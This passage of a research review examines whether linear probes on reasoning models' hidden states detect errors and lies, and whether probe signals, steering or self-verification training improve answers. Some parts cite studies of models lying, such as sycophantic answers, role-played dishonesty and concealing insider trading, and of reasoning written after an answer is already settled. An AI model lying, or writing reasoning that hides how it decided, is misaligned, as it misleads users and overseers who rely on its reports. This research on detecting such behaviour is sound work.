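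Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a probe's failure on a new subject doesn't mean the model lacks a truth signal shared across subjects. They probed Llama 3.3 70B on true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others. But nearly all of these probes failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model lied, either by changing its answer to agree with the user or because the prompt told it to play a dishonest person. A single probe trained on all the data did well everywhere. Ying and colleagues argue that a probe trained on one subject can fail elsewhere because it picks up a mixture of shared and subject-specific signals.

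That argument is correct, but the success of the joint probe doesn't show that a shared signal exists either. A hidden state could contain two numbers, one that rises only with errors in mathematics and another that rises only with errors in trivia. A probe that adds the two would work on both subjects without any shared signal. Azizian and colleagues found much the same thing in practice. Their probe trained on all seven sets was only slightly worse than the seven separate ones, and adding up the weights of the separate probes worked about as well. The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, since both find that one probe can work on every subject it was trained on.

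Ying and colleagues also report that a reweighted measure of similarity between two probes explains 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine between their weights. The 98% figure is partly expected, because the reweighted measure is algebraically the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The probe trained on that data is nearly perfect, so any probe whose scores correlate closely with its scores must also do well. The result still weakens Azizian and colleagues' use of the ordinary cosine as evidence that subjects are unrelated.

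A new subject is a poor test of a probe if the format stays the same. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe transferred between geography, science and history with an AUROC of 1.000 for all six train-test pairs. All the statements followed one template, and the paper leaves testing on a different format to later work.

A probe can fail much worse when the format changes but the subject stays the same. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on plain factual statements, which were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the same kind of statement, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement as truer than the true ones. Probes from the middle layers did well on both. One explanation is that the early probes detected whether the words belong together.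 "Paris" and "France" belong together both in the true statement "Paris is in France" and in the false statement "Paris is not in France". Testing only on the training format would not have shown which layers to avoid.

### New languages and benchmarks in code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested probe transfer on programs, which can be checked for correctness by running them. Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b each wrote ten programs per problem and judged each of their own programs with a single Yes or No. The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state directly before that verdict to predict either whether the program passes its tests or whether the verdict is right. Predicting whether the verdict is right is directly relevant to unreported errors because, when a model accepts a program,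 its verdict is wrong if and only if the program is incorrect.

| Probe trained on → tested on | Program, Qwen3-Coder | Program, gpt-oss | Verdict, Qwen3-Coder | Verdict, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One programming language → same language | 0.878 | 0.859 | 0.761 | 0.774 |
| One programming language → another | 0.790 | 0.693 | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| LiveCodeBench → LiveCodeBench | 0.844 | 0.793 | 0.699 | 0.829 |
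| LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench | 0.656 | 0.575 | 0.480 | 0.478 |
| BigCodeBench → BigCodeBench | 0.688 | 0.649 | 0.639 | 0.507 |

*AUROC of linear probes. LiveCodeBench has algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench has practical tasks that use software libraries.*

Probes lost less performance when moved between Python, C++ and Java than when moved from one Python benchmark to another. On the new benchmark, probes for program correctness still worked to some degree, and for Qwen3-Coder they did nearly as well as a probe trained on that benchmark. Probes for the verdict fell to chance. A probe that can find errors the model wrongly accepts on one benchmark may therefore fail to find such errors on another.

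Even the better result mostly reflects how difficult the problems are. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem, without any code, predicted program correctness with an AUROC of 0.891, compared with 0.886 for the probe on the judging prompt. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, the judging probe's AUROC dropped to 0.553. For gpt-oss, there was a real signal about individual programs, with a within-problem AUROC of 0.772, but it weakened to 0.609 in a new programming language.

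### Solutions by another model

In Campos and colleagues' study, each model judged only its own programs. Models often critique work they didn't write, so a probe trained on a model's own traces may have to judge another model's solutions. The same text in the same context produces the same hidden states whoever wrote it, so authorship matters only through the style of the solutions and the mistakes in them. Another model's mistakes may be easier to detect, for the same reason that injected errors are.

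The closest evidence comes from Ying and colleagues, who tested transfer in the opposite direction. They trained probes on true and false statements written mostly by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the probes worked on most of the tests in which Llama itself had produced the lies, such as concealing insider trading. This is encouraging evidence that the signal is similar whichever model wrote the text, but it concerns deliberate falsehoods, not slips in a calculation. A better test would be to train a probe on the probed model's own traces and check it on other models' solutions in ProcessBench, which covers twelve models.

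### Why transfer fails

Hidden states may contain no general signal of correctness, only separate signals for separate skills. Or they may contain a general signal, but the probe relied on something else that correlated with errors in its training set, such as difficulty, length or format.

There is clear evidence that probes rely on such accompanying features. The reversed scores on negated statements are one example, and the probe that had access only to the programming problem is another. Campos and colleagues also restricted what a probe could use. They swapped parts of the hidden state between runs to learn six directions that control whether the model answers Yes or No. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe limited to those directions was about as good as the full probe at predicting whether the verdict was right in the programming language it was trained on (0.758 against 0.761), and better in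 a new one (0.728 against 0.668). Random sets of six directions reached only 0.48 to 0.61. Using the rest of the hidden state therefore made predictions worse in the new language. For gpt-oss, though, the restricted probe was no better than the full one in a new language.

The best evidence against a general signal is that Azizian and colleagues' probes failed on a subject left out of training. But six training sets may be too few, and a probe can learn a different shortcut for each. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on more than 40 data sets transferred well to new tasks.

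An experiment that separates the two explanations would have to remove the shortcuts before it tests transfer:

1. In each of many subjects, collect right and wrong attempts at the same problems, with similar lengths and formats.
2. Train a probe on all the subjects except one, and test it on pairs of attempts at the same problem in the remaining subject.
3. Repeat this with more and more training subjects.
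4. Compare the scores with those of a probe trained on the remaining subject itself.

If a general signal exists, the score on the unseen subject should rise with more training subjects, approaching the score of a probe trained on that subject. If each skill has its own signal, the score on the unseen subject should stay near 0.5 while the subject's own probe does well. If the subject's own probe also stays near 0.5, the earlier high scores in the subject probably came from shortcuts.

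Probes may rely on signals that are shared by several subjects but not all of them. Ying and colleagues removed from the hidden states everything that a linear probe could use to classify one type of statement, then retrained the probes. The probes for the other types still classified their own data perfectly, and they transferred to some types but not others. However, the statements were single sentences, not steps in a reasoning trace.

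A failure in the proposed experiment would also rule out only a general signal that a linear probe can find. Sun and colleagues recovered digits from hidden states with about 90% accuracy using a circular probe, while a probe that fitted the digits to a straight line recovered almost nothing from the same states.

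## Getting the model to act on the signal

Researchers have tried several ways to improve a model's output using a probe's score. The least invasive methods only use the score to choose which of the model's attempts to keep. More invasive ones prompt the model to try again, change its hidden states while it writes, or retrain it.

### Stopping early and dropping weak attempts

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep checking it. Zhang and colleagues used their probe to stop this checking early for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH. They scored each intermediate answer and took the first one above a cut-off as the final answer. With a cut-off of 0.9, the model wrote 19% fewer tokens and accuracy stayed at 88.6%. With a cut-off of 0.85, it wrote 24% fewer tokens and accuracy fell to 88.2%, a loss of about two problems in 500.

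They also tried stopping every trace after a fixed number of answers. With roughly the same number of tokens, that rule reached 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe with a cut-off of 0.8. This doesn't prove that the probe judges individual answers, because a probe that only recognized easy problems would also stop early where the first answer is usually right.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes whether its answer is right but uses that information inefficiently. The long rechecking could also be a habit the model picked up when it learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1. Either way, the method reduces unnecessary checking but doesn't correct mistakes, and none of the cut-offs they report raised accuracy.

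Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, used a probe to drop weak attempts before the model had finished them. Their method, STEP, has a reasoning model write 64 traces for a problem in parallel. A small network scores the last-layer hidden state at the end of each paragraph, and a trace's score is the average of its paragraph scores so far. When the processor runs out of memory, STEP deletes the trace with the lowest score. The surviving traces then vote on the answer, weighted by their scores.

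Suppose five traces remain. Three give the answer 12, with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and two give 15, with scores of 0.8 and 0.4. The weighted vote picks 12, by 1.6 to 1.2, even though the highest-scoring trace gives 15.

They trained the network on 5,000 right and 5,000 wrong traces for old contest problems, labeling every paragraph right or wrong according to its trace's final answer. They then tested three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on contest mathematics, science, code and logic. STEP beat a plain majority vote in all 15 published comparisons, by 1.8 points on average, and cut the time per problem by 8 to 74%.

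It's hard to tell how much of the accuracy gain comes from the probe. Another method, which prunes by token probabilities, did better than STEP in two of the 15 comparisons, and the main comparison doesn't include random pruning. Pruning can only remove unfinished traces, so it tends to remove long ones. On one contest problem, wrong traces averaged 42,500 tokens and right ones 35,300, so even random pruning might improve accuracy.

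Yuan and colleagues tried a simpler rule, in which the model writes N traces and the researchers keep the one with the lowest error score from the probe.

| Model | Attempts | Random pick | Lowest error score | Majority vote | At least one attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
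| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

*Share of problems solved under each way of choosing the answer.*

The probe's pick was between 2 points worse and 6 points better than a random one, and it never beat the majority vote. The last column shows there was plenty of room to do better.

The likely reason is that selection compares attempts at the same problem, so recognizing which problems are hard doesn't help. Yuan and colleagues trained their probe on one trace for each of 100 problems, so its training data never included both a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem. Liang and colleagues drew their training traces from 64 solutions per problem, and they also kept the vote, which carries information of its own. Either difference could explain why their method did better.

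### Asking the model to try again

Yuan and colleagues also prompted the models to review their solutions and correct any errors. Accuracy fell from 60% to 57% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 70% to 67% for Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers asked for revisions only to answers they knew were wrong, accuracy rose by 1 point.

The prompt led the 3B model to fix about one in 40 of its wrong answers. Its overall accuracy still fell by 3 points, so it must also have changed about one in 15 of its right answers to wrong ones, a loss of about 4 points.

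The paper's text attributes the 3-point loss to retrying when the probe flags an error, but the row reporting that loss is for retrying every solution. The only row that involves the probe shows no change, and there the probe apparently chooses between the original and the revision. Even retrying exactly when there was an error gained little, so a better probe could hardly have made this method work.

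The prompt didn't tell the model that its solution was wrong, or where the error was. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) suggests that this matters. It cites Tyen and colleagues, who found that models can repair errors when told which step is wrong. In its own experiments, inserting an expression of uncertainty at the point of failure reliably steered the models towards a repair, but the models failed to detect the errors themselves as they wrote. A probe could in principle trigger the insertion, but it would have to find the right step, which probes do poorly. The recheck instruction that Goel and colleagues inserted also corrected no answers in Qwen2.5-3B.

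Retrying on a probe's signal did work in an earlier and much simpler setting. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on computer-generated word problems. Numbers in these problems wrap around at 23 (17 + 13 gives 7), so arithmetic is never the difficulty. Each step of a solution names a quantity and then computes it. The usual mistake is to name a quantity before working out everything it depends on.

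After the model wrote a quantity's name, a nearly linear probe could tell with 99% accuracy whether that quantity was ready to compute, but on the model's own mistakes it was right only about 60% of the time. The researchers checked the probe after every sentence. If it indicated a mistake, they deleted the sentence and had the model write a new one, with at most ten retries per solution. The model's accuracy improved more than with beam search, a standard method that keeps several candidate continuations and favours the most probable.

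Deleting the sentence probably makes the difference because the model then doesn't have to contradict anything it has written, and a random draw gives it another chance to choose the right quantity. As Ye and colleagues point out, the correction relies on chance, so it can take many attempts. It can't fix a step that the model always gets wrong.

### Changing hidden states while the model solves a problem

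Two short formulas describe steering and activation patching, the methods from the trivia experiments. For a hidden state h, a steering vector v and a strength α, steering gives:

h′ = h + αv

Patching mixes in a hidden state from another run, and with α at 1 it replaces h completely:

h′ = (1 − α) h + α h_other

Yuan and colleagues used a variant of steering that subtracts what their probe detects. They took the probe's weights w, scaled them to length 1 to get a direction ŵ, and changed the hidden state during generation:

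h′ = h − α (h · ŵ) ŵ

The product h · ŵ is the hidden state's component along the probe's direction, c. Steering changes it to (1 − α)c, which removes the component when α is 1, reverses its sign when α is 2, and gives −7c when α is 8. At α = 8, a component of −1, which counts towards a right answer, becomes +7, far on the side that indicates errors. Strong steering of this kind therefore doesn't consistently push the model away from mistakes.

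The researchers may also have removed a slightly different direction from the one the probe uses. The probe learned its weights from standardized hidden states, but the simplified code in the paper's appendix subtracts the direction from the raw hidden state. The full pipeline may convert between the two.

Steering had small effects on accuracy. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 53% to 55 or 56% at strengths of 0.5 to 5 and fell to 47% at 8. The 7B model's accuracy was 60% without steering, 60 to 62% at strengths up to 5, and 64% at 8. The tests normally used 200 problems, so differences of 2 to 4 points could easily be chance.

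The patching experiment used problems that the model solved on some attempts but not others, and inserted hidden states from a correct trace into a new attempt.

| Change to the hidden states | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Replace with states from a right trace | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Mix in 30% from a right trace | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Mix in 50% from a right trace | 0.00 | 0.07 |
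| Subtract the error direction, α = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 2 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

*Share of problems solved.*

Yuan and colleagues conclude from these results that the error signal is diagnostic, not causal. They compare the probe to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but not cure it.

The collapse under patching is weak evidence for that conclusion. At the same position, one trace may be halfway through a multiplication while another is starting a new step. Mixing their states in equal parts produces a state that matches neither text, so the model would probably write nonsense whether or not it normally uses the error signal. The mixture did more damage than full replacement, which suggests that the mixing itself caused the collapse. Kumaran and colleagues got a much more informative result in their trivia study by restoring one state at a time from a run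 on the same question and answer.

The last two rows are a better test because they change only the probe's direction. In those rows the 7B model improved from 0.33 to 0.47, which contradicts the claim that all the interventions failed. But the published fractions fit a set of 15 problems, so the gain would be from five solved problems to seven. Halving the component and reversing it also gave the same score, although a real effect should presumably depend on the strength. The gain is too small to show that the signal is causal, and the experiments are too small to rule it out.

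Yuan and colleagues measured only whether the final answer was right. A model could use the signal in other ways, such as deciding whether to recheck a step or how much confidence to state. Testing this would require changing the error direction and counting how often the model rechecks its work, as well as how often it answers correctly.

### Steering the critique with VerifySteer

Zhou and colleagues steered the model while it critiqued a solution written by another model. Failed critiques often just repeated the solution's numbers, so the researchers guessed that the model leans towards accepting or rejecting a step before it writes the paragraph about that step. So they steered at the paragraph break before that paragraph.

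To build a steering vector for stricter critiques, they started from 500 flawed solutions and kept those that the model approved in some of its 16 critiques and correctly faulted in others. In each of those critiques they used keywords such as "correct" and "mistake" to find the paragraph about the faulty step, then saved the hidden state at the break before it. The vector is the difference between two averages:

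d_strict = (average state before a correct rejection) − (average state before a wrong acceptance)

They built a second vector, d_lenient, in the same way from 500 correct solutions, by subtracting the average state before a wrong rejection from the average before a correct acceptance. During a new critique, they add the chosen vector at every paragraph break and rescale the result to its original length:

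h′ = ‖h‖ × (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖

Adding a scaled vector αd of (2, −1) to a toy state (3, 4), which has length 5, gives (5, 3), which has length about 5.83. Scaling the result back to length 5 gives about (4.29, 2.57), so the state's direction changes but its length does not.

On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the best setting of d_strict cut Qwen3-8B's wrong approvals of flawed solutions by 33.3%, and the best setting of d_lenient cut its wrong rejections of correct solutions by 56.5%. The effect was strongest around layer 22 of 36. These figures are the best from about 45 combinations of layer and strength tested on the same problems, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

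With d_strict, the critique of the bandage solution corrected −16 + 100 from 69 to 84 and the result to x + 59. In another case, the plain critique approved the equation a⁴ − 152a² + 196 = 0 by repeating it, while the steered critique expanded the expression itself and got 197 instead of 152. The steering vector is the same for every problem and contains neither 84 nor 197, so the model must have worked out these numbers itself. It could already do the sum without steering, but the example doesn't show that it had registered the error before it started the critique.

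Every flawed solution that Zhou and colleagues used to build the vector contains an error that the model caught in at least one of 16 tries. The vector therefore separates the model's successful critiques from its failed ones on errors that it can sometimes catch, but provides little evidence about errors that the model never reports.

Adding d_strict everywhere also makes the model reject more correct solutions. VerifySteer, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, tries to avoid this by deciding when to steer:

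1. A probe uses the hidden states of the problem and solution to estimate the chance that the whole solution is correct.
2. If that chance is low (for Qwen3-8B on ProcessBench, 0.5 or less), the method uses d_strict. If it is high (0.7 or more), it uses d_lenient. In between, it doesn't steer.
3. At each paragraph break, it adds the vector only if the hidden state doesn't already point sufficiently in that direction, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

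The probe is a three-layer network trained on 7,152 labelled solutions for ProcessBench and 2,448 for Hard2Verify. VerifySteer uses the probe's estimate to choose which way to steer the critique, so of these methods it comes closest to getting a model to write down what a probe detects.

The scores below are F1 = 2ab / (a + b), where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the model identified the step with the error and b is the share of correct solutions it accepted.

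| Model and test | Method | Faulty step found | Correct solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ProcessBench | Plain prompt | 12.0% | 85.5% | 20.9 |
| | Stricter prompt | 16.0% | 60.5% | 25.1 |
| | Stricter prompt, vote of 4 critiques | 16.2% | 67.8% | 26.0 |
| | VerifySteer | 19.1% | 68.8% | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, ProcessBench | Plain prompt | 55.2% | 82.2% | 65.9 |
| | Stricter prompt | 60.6% | 83.2% | 69.9 |
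| | Stricter prompt, vote of 4 critiques | 64.3% | 82.8% | 72.2 |
| | VerifySteer | 63.7% | 83.7% | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B thinking, Hard2Verify | Plain prompt | 12.8% | 94.0% | 22.4 |
| | Stricter prompt | 18.0% | 78.6% | 29.1 |
| | Stricter prompt, vote of 8 critiques | 18.8% | 92.1% | 31.2 |
| | VerifySteer | 21.5% | 76.2% | 33.4 |
| FARE-20B, Hard2Verify | Its own prompt | 28.5% | 76.2% | 41.5 |
| | Its own prompt, vote of 8 critiques | 28.3% | 87.3% | 42.7 |
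| | VerifySteer | 37.3% | 81.0% | 51.1 |

*VerifySteer also uses the stricter prompt, or FARE's own. The ProcessBench percentages are averages over its four sets of problems.*

Part of the improvement over the plain prompt comes from the stricter prompt. For Qwen3-8B on ProcessBench, the stricter prompt adds 4.0 points of F1 and steering adds another 2.4. Taking a vote over four ordinary critiques does about as well as steering but takes four times as much computation. On Hard2Verify, steering helped Qwen3-8B find the faulty step in five or six more of the 158 flawed solutions, but the model accepted one fewer of the 42 correct ones.

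Steering most clearly improved FARE-20B, a model already trained on 2.5 million examples to evaluate answers. With steering, it found about 14 more faulty steps and accepted two more correct solutions. Greater strictness alone can't explain both gains, because it would make the model accept fewer correct solutions.

The ProcessBench scores are slightly inflated because Zhou and colleagues chose the final steering layers by how well they worked on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, and set the steering strength for Qwen3-8B separately for easier and harder problems.

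### Steering with a critique vector

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan and colleagues' study of silent recovery, used a vector from a different contrast. For each of 1,000 GSM8K questions, the researchers paired a run that recovered silently from an injected error with a clean run that also ended in the right answer. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each final answer, subtracted the clean average from the recovered one, and averaged the differences over all the questions. They then converted this critique vector into the words it makes more likely, which included "Wait", "Nope", "wrongly" and "however".

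Adding the vector with α at 1 made four reasoning models find the first faulty step in other solutions about 5 points more often on ProcessBench. Negative values made them find it less often. In one test, the 32-billion-parameter model had to check a solution containing 7 + 2 + 20 = 30. Without steering, it wrote that this looked correct. With steering, it first accepted the sum, then rechecked it and got 29. Steering also made Qwen3-4B reject slightly more correct solutions.

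Steering with the vector also helped models recover from errors while solving problems. Without steering, Qwen3-4B correctly answered 77% of the GSM8K problems with an injected error. Steering raised this to nearly 90%, and reversing the vector lowered it to just over half. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop thinking also helped, and steering improved accuracy further.

On ordinary problems, without injected errors, the benefit mostly disappeared. Across four models and four benchmarks, steering raised accuracy in seven of the 16 published comparisons, left it unchanged in seven and lowered it in two, although Phan and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. The 8-billion-parameter model didn't improve on any benchmark. The largest gain on a big test set was from 57.7 to 62.9%, for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, but that baseline is strangely low, since the same model gets about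 96% right in another of the paper's experiments. Phan and colleagues suggest that a vector derived from simple arithmetic slips doesn't help where the model lacks the necessary knowledge, and that steering every token can make a model revise correct work.

### Why a verdict is easier to steer than a solution

A verdict has only a few possible values, so a push in one direction can change it, but solving a problem requires a particular number. In the bandage problem, a signal meaning "wrong" rules out x + 44 without identifying x + 59 as the right expression.

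The model may also settle the verdict before it writes the reasons, which fits Zhou and colleagues' result. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) investigates this possibility in models that use tools, whose written reasoning may justify a decision already present in the hidden states. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) treats what a model encodes and what it writes as separate directions in the hidden states. It uses a probe for each direction on the question of whether a mathematical problem is solvable, and tests the directions with steering. If the two are separate, a steering vector can change what the model reports without improving what it has worked out.

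Once the model is inclined to object, it has to give a reason, and it finds one by redoing the calculation. The steered bandage critique contains the right sum because Qwen3-8B can add 100 to −16. But while solving a problem, a model often has no correct result to use instead. Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which uses the same synthetic problems as Ye and colleagues, traced many mistakes to hidden states that wrongly marked a quantity as ready to compute or as necessary for the answer. Some of these mistakes were detectable before the first written step. Making such a model more doubtful won't by itself give it the missing information.

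The silent-recovery result fits this explanation too. Steering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy sharply when GPT-5 had inserted an arithmetic error that the model could correct. It improved accuracy little on ordinary benchmarks, where the remaining mistakes were the model's own. So steering can improve a solution when the model can do the step correctly and only needs to redo it.

But the experiments differ in more than their targets. Zhou and colleagues compared successful and failed critiques of the same solutions, which holds problem difficulty constant. Yuan and colleagues used the weights of a probe that had learned mostly from differences between problems, so their direction may partly encode difficulty, and changing it wouldn't make a problem easier. Success is also less demanding for verdicts, since a model can catch more errors just by being stricter, while no such shortcut helps it solve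 more problems.

A fairer comparison would build the steering vector for solutions the way Zhou and colleagues built theirs. Researchers would collect continuations from the same point in a trace, some that get the next step right and some that get it wrong, and take the difference between the two groups' average hidden states at the break before that step. If steering with this vector still failed on steps the model sometimes gets right, the difference between verdicts and solutions would be real.

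### Training a model to correct or check itself

Ye and colleagues also tried to build error correction into their models from the start. They trained the models on solutions containing wrong steps, each followed immediately by a correction, a format they call retry data. Even when about half the steps had an error inserted before them, the trained model rarely wrote a wrong step, and it corrected itself when it did. It also solved more problems than a model trained on the same amount of error-free text.

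The timing of this training mattered a great deal. After a model had been trained on error-free solutions, adjusting a relatively small share of its parameters with retry data barely improved its accuracy. Retraining all the parameters worked with enough data, but that amounted to continuing the original training. A similarly light adjustment was enough, though, to teach a model to detect its errors with more than 99% accuracy, so in this setting correcting errors was a separate skill from detecting them.

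The researchers also found an easy way to make retry data. At each step they inserted a random later step from the same solution as a fake error, then gave the correct step. This worked almost as well as carefully constructed mistakes, probably because it resembles the models' usual mistake of jumping ahead. The result may not carry over to real mathematics, which involves more kinds of error, including the arithmetic errors that these problems exclude. Wu and colleagues tried a similar recipe on natural errors and failed to get self-correction.

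In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models to judge their own work. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. In each round, the model wrote eight solutions per problem and a script checked the answers. They dropped problems on which every attempt had failed and chose equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. They then asked the model whether each solution was correct and rewarded it only for a right verdict. For comparison, they trained other copies in the usual way, with rewards for solving problems.

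| Model | Right verdicts, before training | After training to solve | After training to judge | Problems solved, trained to solve | Problems solved, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

*Verdicts are on solutions by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The share of problems solved is an average over six mathematics benchmarks.*

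Training a model only to judge solutions made it about as good at solving problems as training it to solve them, and the model used fewer tokens. The 7B model trained to judge wrote an average of 1,152 tokens per problem, compared with 4,458 for the 7B model trained to solve. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the 1.5B and 7B models their best average accuracy, 22.7% and 40.3% respectively.

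Learning to judge also made the model's verdicts more useful for choosing among its attempts. Before training, adding the 1.5B model's own verdicts to a majority vote changed accuracy by −3.6 to +0.2 points on four benchmarks. After training, the change was 0 to +3.4 points. The largest gain is a single problem on a 30-problem contest.

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems. The 7B model trained to judge recovered more often than the other versions. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that the model detects errors in its own reasoning, but GPT-4.1 wrote these mistakes, and models catch errors they didn't make more easily than their own.

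The verdict scores leave some doubt about what the models learned. They combine correct acceptances and correct rejections, so part of the gain may come from a shift in the models' bias toward accepting or rejecting solutions, which training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions would encourage. The 7B model also scored only 0.7 points higher when trained to judge than when trained to solve.

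None of this training used a probe, so it doesn't show whether the models' written verdicts came to draw on information that was already in their hidden states. A researcher could test that by fitting a correctness probe to the same model before and after this training and comparing the probe's AUROC with that of the verdicts. If the probe's AUROC stayed the same and the verdicts' rose toward it, the training would have taught the model to report what it already encoded. If both rose, the model would have learned to recognize errors it previously missed. Yuan and colleagues suggest training on the probe's signal, either by fine-tuning or by using its score as a reward, but they haven't tried it.

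## Why the signal may not reach the text, and what that implies

If a probe catches errors that a model's critiques miss, even at the same false-flag rate and on attempts at the same problems, the gap is real and could have at least four causes.

| Explanation | What happens in the model | What experiments should find |
|---|---|---|
| Unread signal | The hidden state distinguishes wrong steps, but the computation behind the verdict doesn't use that information | Copying the information to where the check happens improves the verdict |
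| Early verdict | The model settles on accepting or rejecting before it writes the critique, and the text justifies that choice | Changing the state before the critique flips the verdict, and the written reasons change to match |
| Rewarded approval | Training favoured confident, approving text | The gap grows during that training and shrinks when training rewards accurate verdicts |
| Assembled answer | The model holds the ingredients of the judgement but never combines them, and the probe does so | Larger probes succeed where small ones fail, and the model can't give the judgement even when asked directly |

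More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, a model might settle its verdict early because the result it needs for a proper check isn't available yet.

### Matching digits instead of adding

The clearest evidence that a check can miss information the model has comes from very simple sums. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters short word problems with worked solutions, such as one that adds 5 and 8 to get 13 and concludes that Jane has 13 apples. The model had to complete a sentence calling the solution valid or invalid. The researchers created flawed solutions by putting a wrong number in the sum, in the final answer, or in both. They paired each with a correct solution, and the model got credit only if it judged both solutions correctly.

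| Model | Wrong sum only | Wrong final answer only | Same wrong number in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

*Share of pairs judged correctly.*

The models mostly detected when the two numbers disagreed, but when both were 16, they usually called the solution valid. Yet all four models predicted the right sum every time.

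To find out how the models check a solution, the researchers looked for the internal connections that most influenced the verdict. Many led to attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads in the lower and middle layers responded strongly when the digits of the sum matched those of the final answer. The researchers then ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on solutions where the sum and the final answer were the same wrong number, but gave six of these heads the attention patterns from a solution whose numbers disagreed, multiplied by about three. The model became much better at detecting the errors, though the multiplication made the intervention stronger than anything the model would normally produce.

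A linear probe could find the correct sum only in later layers, after the heads had compared the digits. So the researchers added the layer 22 hidden state at the first digit of the sum to the layer 1 hidden state at the second digit. The model predicts the second digit from the state at the first, and only the second can be wrong because all the results lie between 10 and 19. Accuracy on the hardest errors rose by "around 81%", presumably in percentage points, because a relative rise would only have taken it from 12% to 22%. The method also worked well on the other Qwen model and Phi-3-mini, but less well on Llama.

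The unread-signal explanation predicts this, but the unread information is the correct sum, not a judgement that the step is wrong. The model computes 13 and the text contains 16, but only the researchers compare the two numbers; the check does not. A probe that made the comparison itself would detect the error, as the assembled-answer explanation predicts.

The results for Phi-3-mini support the idea that timing matters. It was the only model whose middle layers already contained the correct sum in a form a probe could read, and it detected the most errors that appeared in both places. However, four models are too few to establish a pattern.

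The models also had to give their verdict in one word. A model that writes a critique can instead write out the sum, and its early layers can then use the result when processing later tokens. The model that critiqued the bandage solution could have done this, but it repeated the wrong result.

### Answers that precede the reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested whether a model's written reasoning leads to its answer or follows it. They gave multiple-choice questions to two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science.

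At many points in each trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the hidden states so far, they used a prompt to cut the model off and make it choose a letter, and they had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and report which answer, if any, the model had settled on. They then measured how much faster Gemini's accuracy rose over the trace than the probe's. If the probe's accuracy rises from 0.7 to 1 while Gemini's rises from 0.3 to 1, the difference in slope is 0.4, which means that the answer was largely settled before the text showed it.

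For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. The text reader could decline to answer, which may have lowered its early scores, but it could also decline on GPQA-Diamond, where the difference for DeepSeek-R1 nearly disappeared. So much of the reasoning on easy questions comes after the answer is settled, while reasoning contributes more on hard questions.

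Boppana and colleagues call the former kind performative, but an early probe prediction doesn't necessarily mean that the model has committed to an answer. On a question about Python, the probe assigned 90% probability to the answer that is right for Python 2. The model then took into account that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to the right answer. Stopping the reasoning when the probe reached 90% would have produced an error.

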